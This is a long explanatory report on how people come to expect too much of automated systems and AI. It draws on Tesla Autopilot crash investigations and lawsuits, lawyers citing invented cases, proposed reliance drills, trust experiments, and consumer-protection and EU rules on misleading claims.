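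The accidental disengagements are better evidence of a false belief. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control, and a driver who turns the wheel hard enough switches off the steering while the cruise control keeps running. Investigators studied 55 such crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A driver who thinks the car is still steering expects too much of it at that moment, even if their general opinion of it is accurate. In the 2024 IIHS survey, Tesla owners tended to think that the steering would stay on, which makes it more credible that drivers who crashed thought so too. But the survey covered different drivers, so nobody knows how many of those who crashed had made this mistake.

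NHTSA also blamed Autopilot's design. The system was easy to switch on and resisted drivers' attempts to steer, but it did little to keep them attentive. The agency added that the name could lead drivers to overestimate the system. The survey of names is stronger evidence for this than the crashes are.

### Why incidents give no rate

These crashes don't show that 82% of Autopilot drivers are inattentive, because the records leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. Suppose Autopilot fails to respond to 1,000 hazards, and drivers are watching the road in 950 of these cases. If attentive drivers crash 1% of the time and inattentive ones 80% of the time, there will be about ten crashes with attentive drivers and 40 with inattentive ones. Inattentive drivers would then account for about 80% of the crashes but only 5% of the drivers.

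To calculate a crash rate, one needs

crashes with the system on / miles driven with the system on.

Crash counts alone can mislead. Of NHTSA's 956 cases, 446 came from a period of more than four years and 510 from the following year. The increase may come from more Teslas, more use of Autopilot or more complete reporting, so it is not evidence that drivers became more careless.

Tesla has extensive mileage data but doesn't learn of every crash. It mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and only if the car has a working antenna and a cellular connection. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. If the same were true of Autopilot crashes and Tesla counted only those in which airbags deployed, the true number would be more than five times Tesla's count. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to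 report crashes, so comparing raw counts could make the company with the best records look the most dangerous. NHTSA therefore relied partly on how avoidable each crash was. This method can reveal a defect without a crash rate, but it can't show how common overreliance is.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether Tesla fixed the defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars to improve the warnings and make it clearer which functions were on. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the cars had received the remedy by the end of 2025. This figure shows how many cars were updated, but not whether their drivers now pay more attention.

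On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) mentions 20 crashes of the same three types since the remedy. It also says owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a copy of the agency's list, still showed the inquiry as open in April 2026.

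The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall average about four a month, compared with 18 a month in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types. The drop may not reflect the remedy, because NHTSA gave no figure for how many miles people drove with the remedied software, and some reports may not have arrived yet. Even a good remedy would leave some crashes, so the 20 don't show that this one failed.

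Crash records can also help show what a system can do. After crashes that included a fatal one, NHTSA examined in a separate inquiry how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system responds to poor visibility. Without such findings, investigators may know that a driver trusted the car but not whether the driver trusted it too much.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers who cite court cases that a chatbot made up leave unusually clear evidence of overreliance. A lawyer can look up a case to check that it exists. If this takes two minutes and a false citation leads to 40 hours of extra work, skipping the check saves time on average only if the chatbot's accuracy is above 1 − 2/2,400, or about 99.9%. Damage to the client or the lawyer's reputation would raise this break-even accuracy. Few lawyers could have good evidence that a chatbot was that accurate.

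In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and cited decisions that did not exist, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. The lawyer said he had not realized that ChatGPT could invent cases. This is a clear example of an inflated expectation, though he also had an interest in presenting his conduct as an honest mistake. Without such a statement, invented citations don't show what a lawyer believed.

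A count of such filings, like a count of crashes, does not give a rate. If courts identified 1,000 of them, that would be 10% of 10,000 filings prepared with AI, but only 0.01% of ten million. The count also leaves out false citations that lawyers catch and remove before filing, and those that nobody notices. More cases might therefore mean that lawyers had become more careless, that more of them used AI, or that judges had started looking for false citations.

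### Planting errors on purpose

An organization that plants errors knows how many there were, so it can calculate what share of them people accepted. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that employers do this, and compares such drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. In the paper's main example, doctors use an AI system to draft replies to patients. The system is set to insert a small but important medical error into about one draft in 1,000, and the organization records whether the doctor tries to send that draft.

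Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose the error.** It should matter, but not be too obvious. It should also make the AI's answer worse than what the person would have produced alone. Where the line is unclear, investigators can plant errors of varying severity. They can edit the output by hand or give the AI a hidden instruction to mislead the user.
2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic, but also the most dangerous. For the email example, the software could block all sending during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply. In some fields, such as the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.
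3. **Run the drill.**
4. **Look for harm.** Investigators correct any effects of the planted error, explain the drill to the people involved, and watch for damage to morale.
5. **Correct overreliance.** They begin with a warning and move on to training if it doesn't help. If many people fail, the organization may need to change how it uses the AI, or stop using it.

Choosing the error is the hardest part of the drill. Hunter and colleagues call people overreliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. In one of their illustrations, an AI answers an exam question with the wrong heart condition. A medical student who would have given the same wrong answer alone is not overreliant by this definition, but would still fail the drill. To distinguish overreliance from mistakes people would have made anyway, an employer needs to know how well they do such tasks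 without AI.

A drill also has to record how people treat correct output. Someone who rejects every draft will catch every planted error but get no benefit from the system. Hunter and colleagues recognize that drills could make people too skeptical, and suggest reminding them afterward that AI can also catch things they would miss.

Results for a single person are too uncertain to justify much of a penalty. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would see about one planted error a month. Even if she catches 95% of them, she has a 46% chance of missing at least one in a year. With 100 such doctors, the organization would have about 1,200 results a year, enough to estimate fairly precisely what share of planted errors the group accepts. It could then look for the causes, such as too little time per email, without singling anyone out.

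The ethical problems with drills come mainly from deception. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious if their employer could trick them at any moment, and that some may switch to AI tools the employer doesn't monitor. Telling staff in advance that there will be drills, without saying when, would be fairer. But people who expect planted errors probably check more carefully, which would help an employer who mainly wants more checking but make the drills less useful to a researcher studying normal behavior.

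Hunter and colleagues report no drills, but they propose a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback after each error. If the third group followed less bad advice than the second but scored lower overall, the drills would have made the students too suspicious. The trial could show whether feedback on planted errors changes behavior within an hour, but it would provide little evidence about doctors who see one planted error a month among hundreds of ordinary emails.

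## Do inflated expectations fall with experience, errors and warnings?

Experience can correct an inflated expectation when users notice the system's errors, but it can also strengthen one, because an unnoticed error looks like a success. Drivers became less attentive over a month with a lane-keeping system, and people who had just used a chatbot went on to use it more, but habit rather than stronger expectations could explain both changes.

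What users learn depends on how many errors they notice. If a system's accuracy is *a* and users notice a share *v* of its errors, they will see an apparent success rate of

1 − *v* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose a program is right 80% of the time. A user who notices only a quarter of its errors will see a success rate of 95%. After 1,000 answers, that user will only be more confident in the wrong figure.

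### Which errors people notice

*Type of automation failure* found that false alarms reduced operators' trust significantly more than misses did. This may be because a false alarm interrupts the user, who can then see that nothing is wrong, whereas a missed hazard may go unnoticed. If so, people may be most forgiving of the most serious errors, since a smoke detector that misses a fire is worse than one that goes off when someone burns toast.

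The formula assumes that people give each noticed error its proper weight, but in experiments they often underestimate a machine's reliability. The students in Skitka's study, for example, thought their aid announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people expect automation to be perfect, so its errors stand out, but *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, notes that recent research has produced contradictory evidence. Experiments may also exaggerate how much people underestimate reliability, because they often pack many errors into an hour.

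People can adapt their behavior without reporting any change in trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colors. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ, so the ratings alone would not have shown that people had adapted.

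When a system becomes more reliable, its remaining errors may be harder to notice. In a driving simulator study by Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, a more reliable system increased drivers' trust but reduced their awareness of the situation around them. Drivers who are less aware of the traffic will probably miss more of the system's mistakes.

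Even attentive users will struggle to notice a small decline in accuracy. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* points out that they have to infer it from a few errors, which occur partly by chance. Suppose a user counts every error and reports a decline if an aid makes at least 15 errors in 100 answers. The user will detect a fall from 90% to 85% accuracy only about half the time, and will report a decline about 7% of the time when accuracy is still 90%.

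### When people see a machine fail

Seeing a machine make errors can lead people to trust it too little. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why an aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when that trust was unwarranted, so it did not help the students tell which aids were good.

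Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, measured expectations in units that can be compared with actual results. In their first study, 361 people predicted how business school students would rank among their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. A statistical model also predicted the ranks, using the same application data. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, or both had turned out. All participants then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine their pay. They earned $1 for each prediction within five points of the student's true rank.

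The table shows how often participants thought the predictions would be that close. The last row follows from the average pay each choice would have earned.

| What participants had seen | Expected of the model | Expected of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual success rate** | **18%** | **14%** |

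Participants who had seen the model's results expected less of it than those who had not, but still far too much. They were also less likely to choose it, even though it was the better choice. People can therefore expect too much of a machine and still rely on it too little, because their choice depends on how they think it compares with the alternative. Those who had seen only the model's results overestimated it by about ten points and themselves by 19, so they wrongly thought they were better than the model.

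This does not explain the choices of people who had seen both sets of results. On average, they correctly expected the model to do slightly better than they would, yet they were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human, especially after seeing the model perform. Participants also thought people were better at learning from mistakes, which might make a human error seem more temporary. But participants got no feedback during the ten paid predictions, so they had little chance to learn. They also stated their expectations after choosing, and may have adjusted them to justify the choice.

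In a larger study with 1,036 people, the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People who had seen no results expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, when the true figure was six. Those who had seen ten of its predictions expected 15 or 16, so experience removed more than half of the overestimate.

The same people expected too little of the model by another measure, the size of its errors. Its predictions were off by about 4.3 ranks on average. People who had seen no results guessed 5.1, and those who had seen both the model's results and their own guessed 6.5, so experience had made their expectations less accurate. The size of the errors mattered more to participants' pay than the number of perfect predictions, because they lost 15 cents for each rank by which a prediction was off.

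In the six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who had not seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. The two sets of results seem contradictory, but they are compatible if people tend to favor algorithms until they see them make mistakes.

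A loss of trust need not last. In *The more you know* (2019), Kraus and colleagues found that trust in an automated car fell after malfunctions and requests to take over, then recovered as the car continued to run without errors. Giving people some control may also make them more willing to use a system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This can increase the use of a good algorithm, but it doesn't help people judge whether an algorithm is good.

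### Do warnings lower expectations?

A warning could correct expectations before any error does harm. Ventura and colleagues tested this with the skin-lesion program described earlier. They randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the program was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

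The demonstration revealed a serious weakness, and comprehension questions suggest that people understood the message. Yet those who saw it trusted the predictions about six points more, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the group without examples. They also estimated the program's accuracy to be about six points higher.

Demonstrating the weakness does not seem to have noticeably lowered trust, but the results don't show that it increased trust either. The group that saw the demonstration had also seen two examples, and its ratings did not clearly differ from those of the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the demonstration. Whether the demonstration improved calibration is unclear, because the answer depended on which measure of the program's performance the researchers used.

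Calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases, but participants never learned which predictions were right. The study is therefore better evidence about experience without feedback than about experience in general.

Information about limits can even protect trust. Kraus and colleagues found that trust fell after malfunctions, but not when people had received clear information about the car beforehand. Dzindolet and colleagues' explanations had a similar effect. A user who knows why a machine fails may regard an error as a known exception instead of a sign of general incompetence. That is sensible if the user can recognize the exceptions, but otherwise the user may just be excusing the errors.

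Knowing more about AI may not correct inflated expectations either. In Ventura and colleagues' study, scores on a short AI knowledge test did not clearly predict trust in the program, whereas a general inclination to trust AI did. This is weak evidence about training, because the test was not very reliable and participants received no training. Skitka did train students, but the training reduced only one of the two kinds of error described earlier.

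### Less trust or better judgment?

A warning that lowers trust does not necessarily improve decisions. Suppose a program answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, but a user expects it to get 95 right and accepts every answer. After a warning, she rejects 20 answers and replaces them with her own, which are right 70% of the time. If the warning mentions only that the program makes mistakes, she rejects answers at random and ends up with about 78 right answers, fewer than if she had accepted them all. If it describes the questions the program tends to get wrong, the 20 answers she rejects include 14 of the errors, and she ends up with about 88 right answers.

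| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rejected | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Final answers that are right | 80 | 78 | 88 |

Both warnings reduce her reliance equally, but only the specific one helps. A study that counted only accepted errors would call both a success.

Even an accurate expectation would not help her here. If she learned that the program was right 80% of the time, she should still accept every answer, because she is right only 70% of the time. Lowering an expectation helps when it falls below the point where a different action becomes better. Suppose she could check an answer in two minutes and an error wasted 20. Checking would then save time if the program were right less than 90% of the time, so lowering her estimate from 95% to 80% would give her a good reason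 to check. Checking 100 answers would take 200 minutes, while the errors would waste 400.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI's stated confidence in its advice sometimes did not match its accuracy. Telling people about the mismatch helped them recognize it and lowered their trust, but they then rejected so much good advice that their decisions did not improve.

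Information about individual answers is more promising. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when its wording matched the model's confidence. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted 94% of correct advice from a more transparent aid and 88% from a less transparent one, with no clear difference in how often they rejected wrong advice. With the less transparent aid, people accepted less correct advice when the aid was less reliable. Reliability made no clear difference to how much correct advice they accepted from the more transparent aid, so its errors did less to put people off its good advice. But people using the more transparent aid rejected less of its wrong advice when it was more reliable, so transparency did not remove the risk that a good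 record leads people to accept wrong advice.

Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's can also reduce overreliance, according to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Ventura and colleagues. But committing to a first answer can make people resist all advice, so researchers judging this remedy also need to measure how much good advice people reject.

### When feedback corrects expectations

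Feedback can correct an expectation only if users learn whether the answers they accepted were right, including those that caused no obvious trouble. An office could do this by checking a random sample. If it checks 50 of the 1,000 answers it accepts in a month and the program is right 80% of the time, it will find about ten errors, and its estimate of the program's accuracy will usually be within 11 percentage points of the true figure. Staff can't get such an estimate from the errors they happen to notice.

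The results also have to be sorted by kind of case to improve discrimination. From a sample of all addresses, Anna would learn that the address-reading program was right 80% of the time, which she already believed. Separate samples of neat and messy addresses would show her where to check. Each sample has to come from the current version of the program. Users also need the same information about their own accuracy, or they may reject a mediocre machine in favor of their own worse judgment.

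Users also still need feedback after they lose trust. Someone who abandons a machine after a few errors never sees its later successes, whereas someone who expects too much of it keeps using it and may eventually notice its errors. Participants in Kraus and colleagues' study regained their trust while they kept using the car. An organization that drops a tool could still run it on a sample of cases, without acting on its answers, and compare them with the staff's.

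## How do courts and regulators decide that a product promised too much?

Consumer law deals with what sellers tell people before they use a product, when they can't yet learn its limits from feedback. Courts and regulators judge whether the seller's message would lead reasonable people to believe something false. They usually don't measure the gap between what buyers expect and what the product can do.

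### The US test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices. In a policy statement that it still publishes, the FTC (1983) sets three conditions for deception:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is "material," meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

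The message only has to be *likely* to mislead, so the FTC doesn't need to find anyone who believed it. But not every misunderstanding counts. The statement quotes an older case in which the FTC said a seller may call a pastry "Danish" even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. If reasonable people understand a claim in two ways and one is false, however, the seller is liable for the false one, so a company can't defend a product name just by showing that many buyers understood it correctly.

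The FTC judges the whole advertisement, so accurate fine print may not rescue a misleading headline. The AutonoDrive experiment supports this approach, since many drivers misunderstood a limit that their training materials had stated. Sellers may exaggerate in ways that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but the FTC rejected this defense for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle." It found that the phrase, alongside the seller's other exaggerated claims, would have made consumers more inclined to believe the antenna was better than others. The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material, meaning that they are likely to affect consumers' decisions about a product.

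Deception and expectation inflation can occur separately. Someone who got the idea from films that cars drive themselves expects too much, but no seller deceived them. An advertisement can also be deceptive even if everyone who saw it already knew its claims were false.

### Subtracting the mistakes people would make anyway

The FTC's statement doesn't specify what percentage of consumers an advertisement must mislead to count as deceptive. The FTC can often work out an implied claim by reading the advertisement, but it sometimes needs evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement. In false-advertising lawsuits, this evidence is often a survey with a control group.

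Suppose researchers show 200 people an advertisement for a driver-assistance system and another 200 the same advertisement without the disputed phrase. They then ask everyone whether the driver has to watch the road. In the first group, 70 people (35%) wrongly say no. In the control group, 24 people (12%) do. The effect of the phrase is

35% − 12% = 23 percentage points.

The subtraction removes people who would have given the wrong answer anyway, because they guessed or had heard it elsewhere. With groups this size, the true effect could plausibly be from 15 to 31 points.

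The result depends on the control advertisement. If both advertisements show a driver with her hands behind her head, the picture may mislead both groups, and subtracting the control group's result will hide the picture's effect. If the control leaves out accurate information about the system as well as the disputed phrase, the difference between the groups will include effects unrelated to the phrase.

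The result also depends on the question. If we treat the plainest name in the IIHS survey as the control, "Autopilot" added 27 points to the share of people who thought hands-off driving was safe, but only about three points to the share who thought napping was safe. The result measures how many people are mistaken, not how large their mistake is. An advertisement that makes 23% of people think a car brakes for 81% of obstacles, when it brakes for 80%, gets the same result as one that makes 23% think they can sleep at the wheel. Courts and regulators handle this difference by asking whether the mistake is material.

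Courts have not fixed a minimum share of people who must be misled, but they have accepted figures of around 15%. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), another appeals court accepted 15% in a dispute over the name of a heartburn medicine, Mylanta "Night Time Strength." By that standard, 23 points would probably be enough if the survey was sound. But the result also depends on whether the researchers subtracted the control group's wrong answers. If 15% of people who saw the claim were wrong and so were 12% of the control group, the claim misled only about 3%.

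### California's case against "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of advertising driver assistance as if it were close to autonomous driving. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability," and to Tesla's statement that the system was designed to be able to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The DMV said that the cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla published this statement, and still could not in December 2025.

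Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek (2026). That may mean the DMV acted unfairly late, but it has little bearing on what buyers understood. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and wrote of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers."

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)." California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla then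 stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it kept both licenses.

The DMV decided that the marketing was misleading under state law, not that the cars were defective. It also made a simpler comparison than those researchers do. The advertisements described something like an autonomous vehicle and the cars were not autonomous, so nobody had to measure how often the system succeeded. The DMV's announcements give no estimate of how many buyers the names misled.

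### When expectations make a product defective

Product liability law, which decides whether a manufacturer must pay for injuries, can judge a product by what consumers expect of it. Under Florida's consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. If drivers expect a car to stop for a parked vehicle and it doesn't, a researcher would say they expected too much, but under this test the unmet expectation can count against the manufacturer if ordinary consumers share it. Florida also has a risk-utility test, which asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

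These tests mattered in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what McGee believed about Autopilot. He knew that it did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop at signs or stoplights, and that he was responsible for driving safely. But he also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked car. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, including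 once on the final trip. He could restore it by parking briefly, so the lockouts gave him little reason to change his behavior.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had looked away and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla also said that its collision systems were designed to respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked one, and that its manual warned drivers about Autopilot's limits.

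Although McGee had not read the manual, Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide whether the warnings were adequate, partly because an expert had testified that the electronic manual was hard to access. She also found that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings, since they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning the risk of injury or death.

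Judge Bloom let the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial. She rejected a claim that McGee's car had been built incorrectly. She also rejected a claim of negligent misrepresentation, because the victims had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether Tesla's advertising was false, although Tesla's statements about Autopilot were part of the evidence.

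The evidence about other drivers was thin by research standards. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That is below the 15% accepted in advertising cases, and the ruling mentions no control group. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Judge Bloom still let Cummings testify about inadequate warnings and training, because an expert may also rely on experience and other evidence. The ruling shows that the victims had enough evidence for a trial, but it does not establish that Autopilot confused most drivers.

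### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation is Tesla's 33% share of the total, which was about $129 million.

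Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Electrek (2026), the company said that the verdict violated Florida law and Tesla's right to due process, and that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), whose latest entry is from July 9, lists the appeal as pending.

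The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, also supports Tesla. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), it and three other groups argue that ordinary consumers in 2019 would not have expected three features that the victims said the car should have had: limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They add that such braking could cause needless stops and rear-end collisions, and that large awards discourage companies from introducing safety technology.

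The point about needless stops is a reasonable objection to one alternative design, and Ford gave a similar reason for its 65 mph limit. The argument about expectations is weaker, because a driver can expect a car to avoid a parked vehicle without knowing which feature would make it do so. The victims also pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already restricted where drivers could use it. However, McGee's own expectation is not decisive, because the test is what ordinary consumers expect, and a driver who was steering and accelerating might not expect the car to take over.

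### What each buyer saw

A survey can show what people conclude from a claim, but not how many buyers saw it. This distinction mattered in a California lawsuit over Tesla's statement that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. The buyers who sued say the statement was false and persuaded customers to pay extra for software that doesn't work. Tesla denies this.

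In 2025 a federal judge let thousands of buyers sue together, reasoning that they had probably seen the statement on Tesla's website. Tesla appealed, arguing that the evidence did not show this, as Law360's *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim* (2026) reports. On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, agreed and threw out the order that allowed the class actions. It found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit continues.

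In the survey example, the disputed phrase misled 23% of those who saw it. If only 40% of buyers had seen it, it would have misled about 9% of all buyers, assuming that those who saw it reacted like the survey respondents. Even if that estimate were accurate, it would not show which buyers were misled.

The Ninth Circuit had also ruled for Tesla in December 2025, in a case brought by investors. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the judges understood Musk to mean that drivers were safer with the technology than without it, not that the technology drove more safely than a human. They noted that Tesla had said the driver must be fully attentive. The ruling does not conflict with California's decision, because the judges considered what Musk had told investors rather than how car buyers understood a name.

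### A new name in Europe

In October 2026 Tesla began calling Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, a change it negotiated with Germany's transport ministry without a court order. Three days before news of the change, the ministry had published a statement calling the old name misleading, because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains responsible. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla offered the new name in talks with the ministry in September, and that Germany is supporting Tesla's application for approval across the EU.

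Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the US, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Lambert notes that Tesla still promises on its German page that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under active supervision. The new name may lower expectations, but we can't tell by how much from the AutonoDrive experiment. To find out, researchers could survey German drivers after showing them the current page with either the old name or the new one.

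### Do European rules set a number?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

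The article sets no maximum rate of overreliance and no minimum share of errors people must catch. The only relevant number it sets is that, with some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Requiring that people be kept aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since the students in Skitka's study kept missing unannounced events after learning about that type of error.

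The Act's original text applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. That date may no longer hold, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act leaves approved road vehicles mainly to separate vehicle laws, so Article 14 does not directly govern Tesla's system.

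UN Regulation No. 171 covers car systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires manufacturers to monitor whether drivers are engaged and forbids them to give customers misleading descriptions of a system's abilities. It sets numerical limits for the car's behavior, such as how soon it must warn a driver who looks away, but no limit on how many drivers may misunderstand what the system can do.

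## Where could the threshold for inflated expectations be set?

A user who thinks a program is right 91% of the time expects too much if the true figure is 90%, but few people would call that a problem. A threshold would separate such small errors from those that matter, but no field seems to have agreed on one. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capability, so even a small excess counts. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), definitions of overreliance agree that it is usually unintentional, comes from misaligned trust or expectations, and leads to measurable failures of judgment or oversight, but none of these points sets a minimum size.

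Researchers would first need a common measure, but Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, on which 80 is twice as much as 40. That would make the three easier to compare, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

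The closest thing to a published cut-off is a set of score ranges for a trust questionnaire. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) showed 938 people a short video about facial recognition, used either by the police or for payments. Participants rated nine statements about the system, then chose one of seven phrases to describe their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely." The researchers used the phrases to divide the questionnaire's scale into ranges, merging the seven groups into four because some neighboring groups' scores did not clearly differ.

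Beltrão and colleagues consider moderate to high trust desirable and complete trust a possible sign of overtrust. But they did not measure how well either system worked, so they can't tell whether anyone's trust was too high. Complete trust in a pocket calculator's addition is justified, but even moderate trust in a lie detector that does no better than chance is too high.

### Marsh and Dibben's cooperation threshold

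Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, expressed trust in numbers so that software agents could base decisions on it. His scale runs from −1, for distrust, to just under +1. He leaves out +1 because he regards complete trust, whatever the evidence, as faith. An agent cooperates if its trust in a particular situation reaches a "cooperation threshold." eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of Marsh's textbook, gives these formulas:

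trust in the situation = utility × importance × general trust

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk / perceived competence) × importance

Utility is what the person stands to gain, importance is how much they want the job done, and general trust is an estimate based on past experience.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to let a robot mow her lawn. She puts the utility at 0.9, the importance at 0.8 and her general trust in the robot at 0.5, so her trust in this situation is 0.36. If she puts the risk at 0.3 and the robot's competence at 0.6, the threshold is 0.40, and she mows the lawn herself. If an advertisement then persuades her that the robot's competence is 0.75, even though the robot is no better than before, the threshold falls to 0.32, and she lets the robot do it.

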